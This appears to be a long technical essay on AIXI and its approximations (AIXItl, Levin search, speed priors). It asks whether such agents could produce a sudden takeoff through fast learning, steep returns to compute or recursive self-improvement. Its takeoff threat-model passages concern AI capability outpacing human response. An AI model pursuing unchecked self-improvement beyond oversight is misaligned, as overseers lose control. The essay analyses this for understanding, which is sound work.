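# AIXI approximations and the question of sudden takeoff

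## AIXI and the meaning of sudden takeoff

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns any environment a computer could simulate and plans optimally within it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, combining Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose results unfold over time. No computer can run AIXI, because the definition contains quantities that no algorithm can compute, so people can only build approximations of it. Would the capability of an approximation that worked well rise gradually or all at once? And could it compete with AI systems built by other methods? Both answers depend on what the definition contains and on what "all at once" means.

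### The agent and its equation

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent sends an action to its environment, the environment returns an observation and a reward (a number), and the agent picks its next action based on the whole history so far. The rewards define the task, so nobody needs to explain it to the agent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a coin game. In each round a player guesses how many heads two 50-cent coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money won is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. With biased coins it may be better to guess none or two, and a good agent has to work this out from past tosses.

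Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, the paper that presented the first practical approximation, give AIXI's choice of action at time *t* as:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\left[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each *q* is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so each *q* is one guess at what the environment is. The condition under the last sum admits only programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far and then continues into one particular future. Each of these programs has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits,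 so every extra bit halves the weight. These weights are the Solomonoff prior, and prediction with them is Solomonoff induction. In this form of the equation, the agent learns by permanently eliminating any program that makes a wrong prediction, while the remaining programs keep their weights.

The square bracket adds up the rewards along a given future, up to a horizon *m* steps away. The sums and maxima to its left alternate, a pattern called expectimax. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum takes the best action at that point, given what the agent will have seen by then. At the far left, arg max picks the first action of the best plan. The agent carries out that action, receives a real observation and reward, and repeats the calculation.

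Suppose only two programs still fit the past, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits (a realistic environment would need far longer ones). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter program has 80% of the total and the longer one 20%. The agent can go left or right.

| Program | Share of weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 bits | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

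If only the next reward counts (*m* = 0), left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.44, so AIXI goes left. If the next two rewards count (*m* = 1), AIXI goes right. Going left twice earns 1.0, and the agent learns nothing from the first move because both programs predict the same reward for it. Going right reveals which program is true. If it is the 3-bit program, the agent gets 0.3, then switches to left for 0.5, for a total of 0.8. If it is the 5-bit program, the agent gets 1.0, then goes right again for another 1.0. The expected total from going right first is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.04, which is more than the 1.0 from going left twice.

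The agent explores here because the expected gain in later reward, within the horizon, is greater than the reward it gives up by exploring. The equation has no separate term for curiosity. Whichever reward the agent receives rules out one program, so four-to-one odds become certainty in a single step.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has a low *K* because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string has a high *K* because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. Environments also have a Kolmogorov complexity. Veness and colleagues note that AIXI can be written as a sum over environments, including chance-driven ones, each with weight 2^(−K). *A Model-Free Universal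 AI* (2026) defines AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy in the weighted mixture of all the environments in its class.

*K* depends on the machine *U*, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. The standard reply, which Legg and Hutter repeat, is that any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translator program. Changing machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to *K*, whatever the object, and for reasonable machines the translator is short.

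That reply works well in the limit of endless data, but less well for a question about timing. A translator of 100 bits can change an environment's starting weight by a factor of 2^100, roughly 10^30, and the agent needs evidence to make up the difference. A badly chosen universal prior may even prevent AIXI from ever coming to act optimally, rather than just delay it, according to proofs by Jan Leike, Hutter and Laurent Orseau cited in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Shane Legg, concedes that the choice of machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

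### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence as a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is an agent, *E* is the set of computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, with simple ones counting for more. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

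AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to fit AIXI's equations. If the measure weighted environments differently, another agent would score highest, so anyone who rejects the weights can reject the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects them. It accepts judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

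The score is also not much use for judging takeoff, which has to be judged on tasks that matter to people. Its value can only be approached in the limit, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. Genewein and colleagues hold that the score rises smoothly with computing power, given ideal algorithms, while the abilities of actual systems may be jagged. But simple environments get most of the weight in the sum, and anything as complicated as running a laboratory gets almost none, so a system could go from useless to superhuman at such work while its score barely changed.

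### Why an approximation has two halves

Veness and colleagues divide the AIXI equation into learning, which is the weighted sum over programs, and planning, which is the expectimax search. No algorithm can compute the sum exactly. The search is computable given a model of the environment, but the number of paths grows as the number of action-and-percept pairs raised to the power of the horizon. With two actions and four possible percepts, each step has eight branches, which makes about a billion paths at ten steps and about 10^18 at twenty. Builders therefore use a smaller class of models instead of all programs and search only part of the tree.

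Good learning does not make up for weak planning. *AIXI Tutorial Part II* (Aslanides and Everitt, 2018) demonstrates this with a small agent in a maze. One tile looks empty but gives 100 points at random, while the agent loses a point with every move. In the easy version, the agent knew everything about the maze except the position of the tile, and its beliefs converged on the truth as soon as it found the tile. In a harder version, it also had to learn the layout, the number of reward tiles and how often each one gave points. It still learned quickly and explored efficiently, but it settled into a routine that was only locally optimal, because its planning horizon was too short for further exploration to look worthwhile.

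### What counts as sudden

A sudden takeoff is a rise from modest to far superhuman capability that is short compared with the time people need to respond. The usual terms are looser. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* distinguishes a "hard" from a "soft" takeoff by speed alone. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* points out that the mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in a 1965 article, was mainly concerned with the start of the explosion, when a human-level machine would soon become much more capable than humans. He was less concerned with how far the process went after that, or how fast.

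The definition uses human time because, as Hutter (2012) explains in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, software minds that speed up along with their whole virtual world may notice no acceleration, while people outside would see it. Hutter also reserves "singularity" for infinite change in finite time, which a sudden takeoff does not require. A three-month takeoff would be sudden for a legislature, but perhaps not for an engineer who is watching the machine and can switch it off.

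### Three routes that discussions run together

In fast learning, the agent improves by receiving more data while its algorithm and hardware stay the same. Good evidence for a takeoff by this route would be a single run, with code and computer held fixed, in which an agent entered an unfamiliar and complicated domain and overtook human experts after little experience. The collapse of belief in the easy maze is fast learning, but it is weak evidence because the designers had told the agent everything except one position. Slow improvement in proportion to the data would be evidence against this route, as would plateaus like the one in the harder maze. AIXI's total prediction error has a proven limit that grows with the complexity of the environment, but this doesn't limit how long learning takes. Genewein and colleagues observe that the physical world runs in real time, so an experiment that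 nobody can simulate takes the same amount of time however clever the experimenter is.

Returns are steep if multiplying computing power by a given factor, or adding a single new idea, greatly increases capability. A takeoff by this route would show up as a system that went from below human level to far above it, over a broad range of tasks, after a doubling of compute or one change of algorithm. Returns are shallow if every equal gain requires another tenfold increase in compute, and they appear to be very shallow for the crudest approximations of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions would need rapidly growing resources for merely linear improvement, and that extra compute for naive search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Progress there came from searching more cleverly. This is evidence against a sudden takeoff through brute force,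 but it doesn't rule out one caused by a single powerful idea.

Speed also depends on how soon the input arrives. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines gains from hardware, spending and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a leap that needed a thousandfold increase would take about three years, even if capability rose steeply near the end. A leap that needed only a new algorithm could be quicker, since existing computers might run it as soon as someone found it.

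Some apparent jumps in ability come from the way people measure it. If a system must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its reliability per step from 80% to 95% lifts its success rate from about 11% to about 60%. A sudden rise on one pass-or-fail test is therefore poor evidence of steep returns unless finer measures of the same ability also jump.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which a system improves the algorithms, hardware or research that produce its own capability. AIXI does not do this. Its equation is fixed, and it already has the maximum score on the measure built around it. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it also cannot represent itself as part of its environment, because it is incomputable and its hypotheses are computable. An approximation scores below the maximum and can be improved, by people or in principle by itself. Evidence of a takeoff by this route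 would be a series of comparable improvements at shorter and shorter intervals, while the human contribution stayed flat or fell. One improvement found by a machine would not be enough. Gains that shrank from round to round, or required ever more resources, would count against a takeoff. Genewein and colleagues leave both outcomes open, but say testing could plausibly slow a takeoff, because a system can keep improving only if somebody or something can test the new versions fast enough.

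The routes can reinforce one another, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a theorem about how few mistakes AIXI makes applies to a fixed agent with unlimited computing power. It has no direct bearing on how much computing power an approximation needs, or on whether that approximation could design a better one.

### What "competitive" means

A method is competitive if it matches the best other methods on the same task with comparable data and computing power. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with another learning algorithm, such as a neural network together with its training procedure. A trained language model has already processed much of the internet, so AIXI should get the same training data before the two are compared. Even then, they say, a specialised method may do better on a particular set of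 benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to win only if the set of tasks is broad enough.

That guarantee doesn't account for the cost of computing, which is where an approximation is most likely to lose to other methods. An approximation could learn more from each observation and still be useless compared with a method that processes a million times more observations for the same money.

The rivals of systems derived from AIXI's equation may be approximations too. Genewein and colleagues describe a view on which training a very large network to predict text is itself a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction, one that improves with scale. They call the arguments for taking this paradigm all the way to superintelligence neither complete nor conclusive. If the view is right, though, the strongest of these rivals already approximate the learning half of AIXI in a different way.

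## Proofs about how quickly a universal agent learns

AIXI's total prediction error has a proven limit no matter how long it runs, but there is no comparable guarantee for its actions. AIXI can predict the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly and still act badly forever. Agents that avoid this need exploration that may be dangerous or extremely slow.

### The limit on prediction errors

Call the true environment μ, and call AIXI's weighted mixture of all computable environments ξ. At every step, each of them gives a probability to each symbol that might come next. Take the difference between the two probabilities, square it, and add up the squares over the possible symbols. The theorem limits the expected total of these errors over the agent's entire life:

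$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_{a}\bigl(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\xi(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this kind of limit as the main justification for using Solomonoff prediction on long sequences of low complexity.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) sets out the steps of the proof. The log-loss of a prediction is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came, so halving that probability adds one bit. The mixture ξ is a sum that includes μ with a weight of at least 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives every sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The mixture's total log-loss therefore exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. The expected total excess is the sum of the expected excesses at each step, and the squared error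 at each step is at most ln 2 (about 0.693) times the expected excess. The expected total squared error is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2.

For an environment with *K* = 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most 693, however long the agent runs. Each step where the next bit is certain but the mixture gives it even odds adds 0.5 to the squared error and uses up one of the 1,000 bits of log-loss, so there can be at most 1,000 such steps. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, likewise bound the number of wrong guesses on a deterministic binary sequence by *K*. In a random environment, the total counts only the distance from the best possible forecast, so a fair coin adds nothing once the mixture gives it even odds. Hutter extended the theory from binary sequences to any finite alphabet in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary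 Sequences*.

The choice of universal machine matters little here, since a 100-bit translator between two machines raises the limit by only 69. But the limit can be large. An environment whose shortest program fills a megabyte has a *K* of about 8 million bits and a limit of about 5.5 million.

The theorem also does not specify when the errors occur. A program that prints ones until step 10^100 and zeros from then on is short, because 10^100 can be written briefly. An agent in that environment would learn the first rule almost at once but would not encounter the second until step 10^100. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the convergence as both fast and slow for a similar reason. The total number of errors is small, but the mixture's confidence in the correct next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function, since some weight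 always stays with programs that change their behaviour at the next step. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a more encouraging result: on a deterministic sequence, the mixture's doubt about the correct symbol at step *t* is below 1/*t* at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

### Why learning can look sudden

Suppose two programs explain everything the agent has seen so far, a false one of 20 bits and the true one of 50 bits. Their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−50), so the odds favour the false program by 2^30, or about a billion, to one. From then on, the true program predicts each new bit with certainty, while the false one gives each new bit probability one half. The agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the observed bit. No single bit can eliminate the false program, but each one doubles the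 odds in favour of the true program.

| Bits since the split | Weight on the true program | Probability given to the correct next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a billion | 50.0% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 25 | 3% | 51.5% |
| 30 | 50% | 75% |
| 35 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The odds are even after 30 bits, and they rise from about 1:1000 to 1000:1 between the 20th bit and the 40th. Someone who watched only the predictions would see near guesswork for 25 bits and near certainty ten bits later, even though every observation added one bit of evidence. The total squared error is about 14.5, well below the limit of 34.7 for a 50-bit environment.

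The size and speed of the jump depend on how wrong the false program is. If it gave each correct bit a probability of 99%, each observation would provide only 0.0145 bits of evidence. The odds would be even after about 2,070 observations, and moving from 1:1000 to 1000:1 would take about 1,380 observations. The change would be hard to notice, because the predictions would improve only from 99% to 100%.

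A fixed algorithm can therefore master a regularity within a few observations, which supports the possibility of a sudden rise in a single skill. A takeoff requires such rises across many skills. In an environment with thousands of separate regularities, the algorithm would learn each one suddenly but at different times, so its average skill could rise smoothly. The average would jump only if many skills depended on the same discovery.

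### Predictors that only come close to the mixture

A predictor that performs slightly worse than the exact mixture can lose the guarantee in environments with low prior weight. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose expected log-loss, averaged over environments by prior weight, is at most η bits worse than the mixture's. Its total error in an environment μ can be of the order of K(μ) + η·2^(K(μ)), and for infinitely many environments no better guarantee is possible.

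The construction takes an opening sequence to which the mixture gives a tiny probability, such as 2^(−30), and alters the predictor so that after this opening it gives even odds to every bit for a million steps. The change adds at most about 0.001 bits of log-loss on average, because the opening almost never occurs. But in a deterministic environment that begins this way, the altered predictor makes a million uninformative forecasts and accumulates a squared error of half a million. If that environment has a *K* of about 30, the exact mixture's squared error is at most about 21.

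This is a worst case. Li and Teng find that the extra error, averaged over environments by prior weight, is only of the order of η. They also find that if no environment is more than *C* times as common in use as it was in training, the average error is at most of the order of log *C* + *C*η. An approximation can thus learn quickly in environments that resemble its training but very slowly in others. Its guarantee is weakest for fast learning in an unfamiliar domain, which a sudden takeoff would need.

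### From good prediction to good action

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a sequence predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's forecasts of its future reward converge to the truth for the policy it follows, but need not converge for actions it never takes.

Theorems about action are stated in terms of an agent's value, the reward it can expect from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Later rewards are discounted, meaning they count for less, and the effective horizon is the stretch of future that still matters. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment of a class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time, so the agent can keep making mistakes forever as long as they become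 rare.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not weakly optimal in all computable environments, because it may stop exploring. This disproved a conjecture by Hutter. Orseau calls the cause the "good enough effect". At some point the agent expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain, so it keeps its current strategy. If the environment changes afterwards, AIXI never finds out. In Leike's version of the theorem, there is an environment in which AIXI's value stays exactly one half below the optimum from some step onwards.

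Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved for every computable way of discounting that no deterministic agent, meaning one whose history fixes its next action, is strongly optimal in every computable environment. Their proof needs only two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must end up earning close to 1/2, so there is a time *T* after which it never again goes down for a long unbroken stretch. The second environment is identical until *T*, but from then on a long enough stretch of downs makes every later down give a reward of 1. The agent never completes that stretch, so it sees the same history in both environments and takes the same actions. In the second environment its value is at most 1/2, while always going down has a value of at least 3/4. As *A Model-Free Universal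 AI* notes, this rules out coming within any tolerance smaller than 1/4 of the optimal value, and it applies to AIXI.

The theorem also rules out weak optimality for every computable deterministic agent, which is more troubling for builders of approximations. An environment can run a copy of the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent is about to take, so the agent never earns any reward. Lattimore and Hutter reply that such an environment is roughly as complex as the agent, and that the world is generally not adversarial. They make an exception for environments that are themselves learning agents, which could lead to an arms race in complexity. An approximation competing against other capable systems would face such environments.

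Asymptotic optimality is also weaker than its name suggests. If an agent walks into a trap it can't escape, even the best policy from there does no better, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think this is unavoidable when an agent has to learn in environments with irrecoverable states. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) accordingly states that a strongly optimal agent will eventually perform optimally "from its position".

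### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

With a bad enough prior, AIXI may never explore. Leike and Hutter build a "dogmatic" prior around any computable policy π, such as always turning left. They add to the mixture an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. This environment gets a prior weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture's weight shrinks to ε/2, where ε is a small number. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

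With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out 99% certain that leaving π is fatal. While it follows π, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can change that 99%. Even if disobeying had the maximum value of 1 under the ordinary mixture, its overall expected value would be only about 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π and does worse than random guessing.

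The same prior barely harms prediction. By Leike and Hutter's figures, programs for the ordinary machine need at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one when ε = 0.01, so the bound on total prediction error rises by only about 5. A guarantee about prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will act well. The choice of machine also undermines the Legg-Hutter score, since for some universal machines a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

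Leike and Hutter consider such a machine an unnatural choice, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. In some settings, dogmatic priors can't hold AIXI back. If only the next reward counts, threats about the future can't deter it, and it succeeds at sequence prediction. Agents of AIXI's kind also become strongly optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes, provided that the effective horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the agent can always get back to any state.

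### Repairs that add exploration

Lattimore and Hutter's own fix is an agent that explores in bursts. At step *n*, it has a 1/*n* chance of starting a burst of about log *n* random actions. Otherwise it acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history. Under geometric discounting, where each reward counts a constant fraction as much as the one before, the effective horizon stays the same length, so the bursts in time become longer than the horizon. Eventually a burst happens to follow the best policy for a whole horizon and reveals any error in the agent's model that reduces its reward. The agent is weakly optimal with probability 1 in all deterministic computable environments, but it is incomputable.

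The agent can take a very long time to discover an error. On this schedule, it performs an average of fewer than 200 random actions in its first million steps and fewer than 600 in its first trillion. If exposing an error takes ten particular actions in a row, with two actions to choose from at each step, the agent needs more than 1,000 random actions on average, so it probably would not have found the error after a trillion steps.

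Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp in 2013. It adds exploration to AIXI and is weakly optimal whichever universal machine is used, so a dogmatic prior has no lasting effect. To achieve this, according to Leike and Hutter, it has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

In Thompson sampling, the agent explores by drawing one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acting for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then drawing again. Leike proves that the agent's value converges to the optimal value, including in environments that involve chance. The up-and-down argument doesn't apply, because an agent that acts at random need not have a fixed time after which it stops exploring. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes, the agent's regret (the total reward it loses compared with the best policy) grows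 more slowly than time, so its average loss per step goes to zero.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves a stronger result for an agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. With probability 1, the agent's value approaches the optimum in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, as long as its horizon is bounded. A similar theorem holds for AIQI, the 2026 agent that explores at random at a fixed rate, but it only guarantees value within a small tolerance of the optimum. All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, so they hold even if exploration has led it into a trap.

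### Learning speed without a deadline

None of the repairs limits how long the agent may take to learn. A useful learning guarantee normally gives the number of steps an agent needs to come within a chosen tolerance with a chosen probability, and requires that number to grow only polynomially as the tolerance and the allowed chance of failure shrink. Leike says this is impossible in general environments. For narrower classes, rates do exist, and he cites a bound by Peter Auer and colleagues for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which total regret grows roughly with the square root of time. The bound on average regret per step therefore halves only when the number of steps quadruples. This guarantees gradual improvement but doesn't by itself rule out faster improvement.

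The case for fast learning therefore rests mainly on the prediction theorem, which shows that a universal agent makes few prediction errors while learning a simple environment. Its performance could rise steeply if data arrive quickly and its policy already selects informative actions. Twenty decisive bits might take a fraction of a second to arrive in a computer game, but almost three weeks in a laboratory that produced one bit a day.

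These theorems also measure learning by the number of observations and don't account for computing time. In the two-program example, 40 bits were enough to decide between the programs because both were already known. But the true program is one of about 10^15 strings of the same length, and an approximation has to find it, or something that predicts as well, before any observation can count as evidence for it.

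## Proofs about the computing power that approximations need

If an approximation of AIXI tries every program up to some length, each extra bit of length doubles the computing power it needs. This is the clearest mathematical argument against a sudden takeoff through more hardware. But nobody has proved that a good approximation must search exhaustively.

Learning something from few observations can still take an impractical amount of computing. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an overview of AIXI, gives the example of RSA encryption. RSA scrambles a message using the product of two large prime numbers. The product is public, and anyone who knows the two primes can unscramble the message. A short program can find the primes by trying one number after another, so AIXI needs only a few bits of evidence to learn decryption. An approximation would have to run that program, which would take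 too long to be practical.

### Approximations without a deadline

A quantity is limit computable if some program prints guesses that converge to the right answer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever someone stops it. Nobody can tell from the guesses alone whether the program has run long enough.

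Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to a total whenever its output matches the data. The total can only rise towards its true value. Each prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so the estimate can rise and fall, but it converges.

AIXI's choice of action is not limit computable, for two reasons. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate could switch between them forever. Detecting the tie is harder than finding the better of two unequal actions. Second, Hutter's original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that never end. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends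 the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward and lets the environment continue forever with no further reward. An agent that knows this and follows the original definition takes the tiny reward.

Both problems can be solved. An ε-optimal agent only has to come within a small margin ε of the best possible value, so it can ignore ties. If it also counts every reward it receives, whether or not the environment continues, it is limit computable even with an infinite horizon. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, also construct a limit-computable agent that explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal.

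AIXI can therefore be approximated in principle, but these theorems don't establish how long it takes. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, no computable agent always stays within 1/9 of the best value. For those machines, nobody can calculate how long the anytime algorithm must run to get that close, because running it for that long would give a computable agent that always does. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

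### How AIXItl works

AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI with fixed limits on computing time, *t*, and program length, *l*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* rejects a more obvious design, which would keep AIXI's planning search and restrict only the environments it considers, because that design guarantees too little. In chess, it would do at least as well as any brute-force player with time *t*, using 2^*l* times as much computing time, but brute-force players are poor at chess.

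AIXItl instead searches through programs for agents, which can use any method of planning. At each step, a program prints an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect up to the horizon. AIXItl follows the highest estimate, so it has to exclude programs that exaggerate. It accepts a program only if there is a formal proof that its estimate never exceeds the reward that AIXI's own mixture of environments predicts for it. The algorithm runs as follows:

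1. Write out every string of a chosen length *l*<sub>P</sub> and check whether it is a proof that some program never overestimates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. Run each remaining program for at most *t* computing steps. If it has not answered by then, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

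Suppose one program prints "left, 0.6", another prints "right, 0.7" and a third runs out of time. AIXItl goes right, and the proof guarantees that the second program's expected reward is at least 0.7. Going left might be worth 0.9, but AIXItl can't take this into account if the first program can justify only 0.6. At the next step, AIXItl compares the programs again and may follow a different one.

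AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. But it needs computing time on the order of *t* × 2^*l* per action, and its one-off proof search takes on the order of *l*<sub>P</sub>² × 2^(*l*<sub>P</sub>) steps. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, a short early account, already gives both figures.

If *l* is 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, and *t* is a million steps, a single action takes about 10^36 steps in the worst case. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need 40 billion years. The proof search takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the search takes roughly 10^307 steps before the agent can take its first action.

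The proof requirement can also exclude good agents. A program may choose excellent actions but be unable to justify a high estimate in time, or its estimates may be valid but have no short proof. Trained neural networks don't come with such proofs, so AIXItl might reject the best agents available. Switching between programs can also hurt performance, because one program may do badly when it takes over from another, much as a chess player may struggle to continue someone else's game.

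### How much program length more compute buys

With *t* fixed, the computation needed per action doubles with every extra bit of program length. The table shows what growth in computing power makes possible, based on Genewein and colleagues' estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| Growth in computing power | Extra program length | Time at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 bit | 3.6 months |
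| 10 times | 3.3 bits | 1 year |
| 1,000 times | 10 bits | 3 years |
| 10^30 times | 100 bits | 30 years |

At this rate, AIXItl would need about 2,400 years to reach programs of one kilobyte. That is optimistic, because the tenfold estimate includes better algorithms and AIXItl's algorithm is fixed. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, hardware and spending alone multiply computing power by about 3.75 a year, which adds only 1.9 bits a year to the program length.

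Each doubling of computing power lets AIXItl search programs one bit longer. Program length is only a rough measure of capability, so that extra bit could add a little capability or a lot. If capability rose in proportion to program length, exponential growth in compute would produce only linear progress. But suppose the shortest program that could learn any human profession within the time limit were 300 bits long. AIXItl might then be mediocre at 299 bits and superhuman at 300, after a single doubling of computing power. Nobody knows whether such a program exists or how long it would be.

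A short program can also acquire a great deal of knowledge, because the length limit applies only to its initial code, not to what it later stores. But a short program may be too slow to be useful. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that short, slow programs, such as those for computing the digits of π, often have long, fast equivalents. The version that could answer in time might be far longer than any program AIXItl can find.

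### Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search needs no proofs because it is used only on problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number, which can be checked by multiplying them. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of *n* bits a share 2^(−*n*) of the computing time (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). It stops as soon as any program prints a correct answer.

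If some 50-bit program could find and check the answer in one second, Levin search would find it within 2^50 seconds, or about 36 million years. The factor of 2^50 stays the same however large the problem is, so theorists treat it as a constant. Hutter notes that people have nevertheless used Levin search successfully when they were careful. It can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning, which doesn't consist of finding an answer and checking it.

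Hutter's own algorithm replaces the large multiplying factor with a factor of 5. Let *p* be any program that provably solves the problem, and let *t*<sub>p</sub>(*x*) be a proven limit on its running time for input *x*. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

steps, where the middle term depends on how long it takes to calculate the limit itself. The algorithm uses 10% of its computing power to search for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit. Another 10% goes to calculating those limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80% runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

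Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the standard way takes about 2*n*³ steps. If a method existed that took only about *n*² log *n* steps, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as long on large enough matrices, even if nobody had discovered that method.

The constants *c*<sub>p</sub> and *d*<sub>p</sub> are the obstacle to using this idea to make a computer suddenly very good at every well-defined problem. By Hutter's formula, *c*<sub>p</sub> grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length, reaching roughly 10^309 steps for a proof of 1,000 bits. Matrices that are "large enough" are therefore too large for any computer to store. Hutter acknowledges that his bounds on the constants are tremendous and presents the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants. His theorem also does not cover poorly specified problems.

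### The speed prior

The Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program takes to run. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that favours explanations a computer can work out quickly. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* motivates it by imagining a programmer who computes all possible universes in the fastest way. Observers should then expect to find themselves in a universe that is quick to compute. *The New AI* concedes that running all the programs at once slows each one by a constant factor that may be huge.

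In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan, Hutter and Leike analyse Schmidhuber's speed prior and a variant of their own. In the variant, a program's weight is 2^(−length) divided by its running time, so running a thousand times longer reduces a program's weight about as much as being 10 bits longer. For example, a 20-bit program that needs a million steps has about the same weight as a 30-bit program that needs a thousand.

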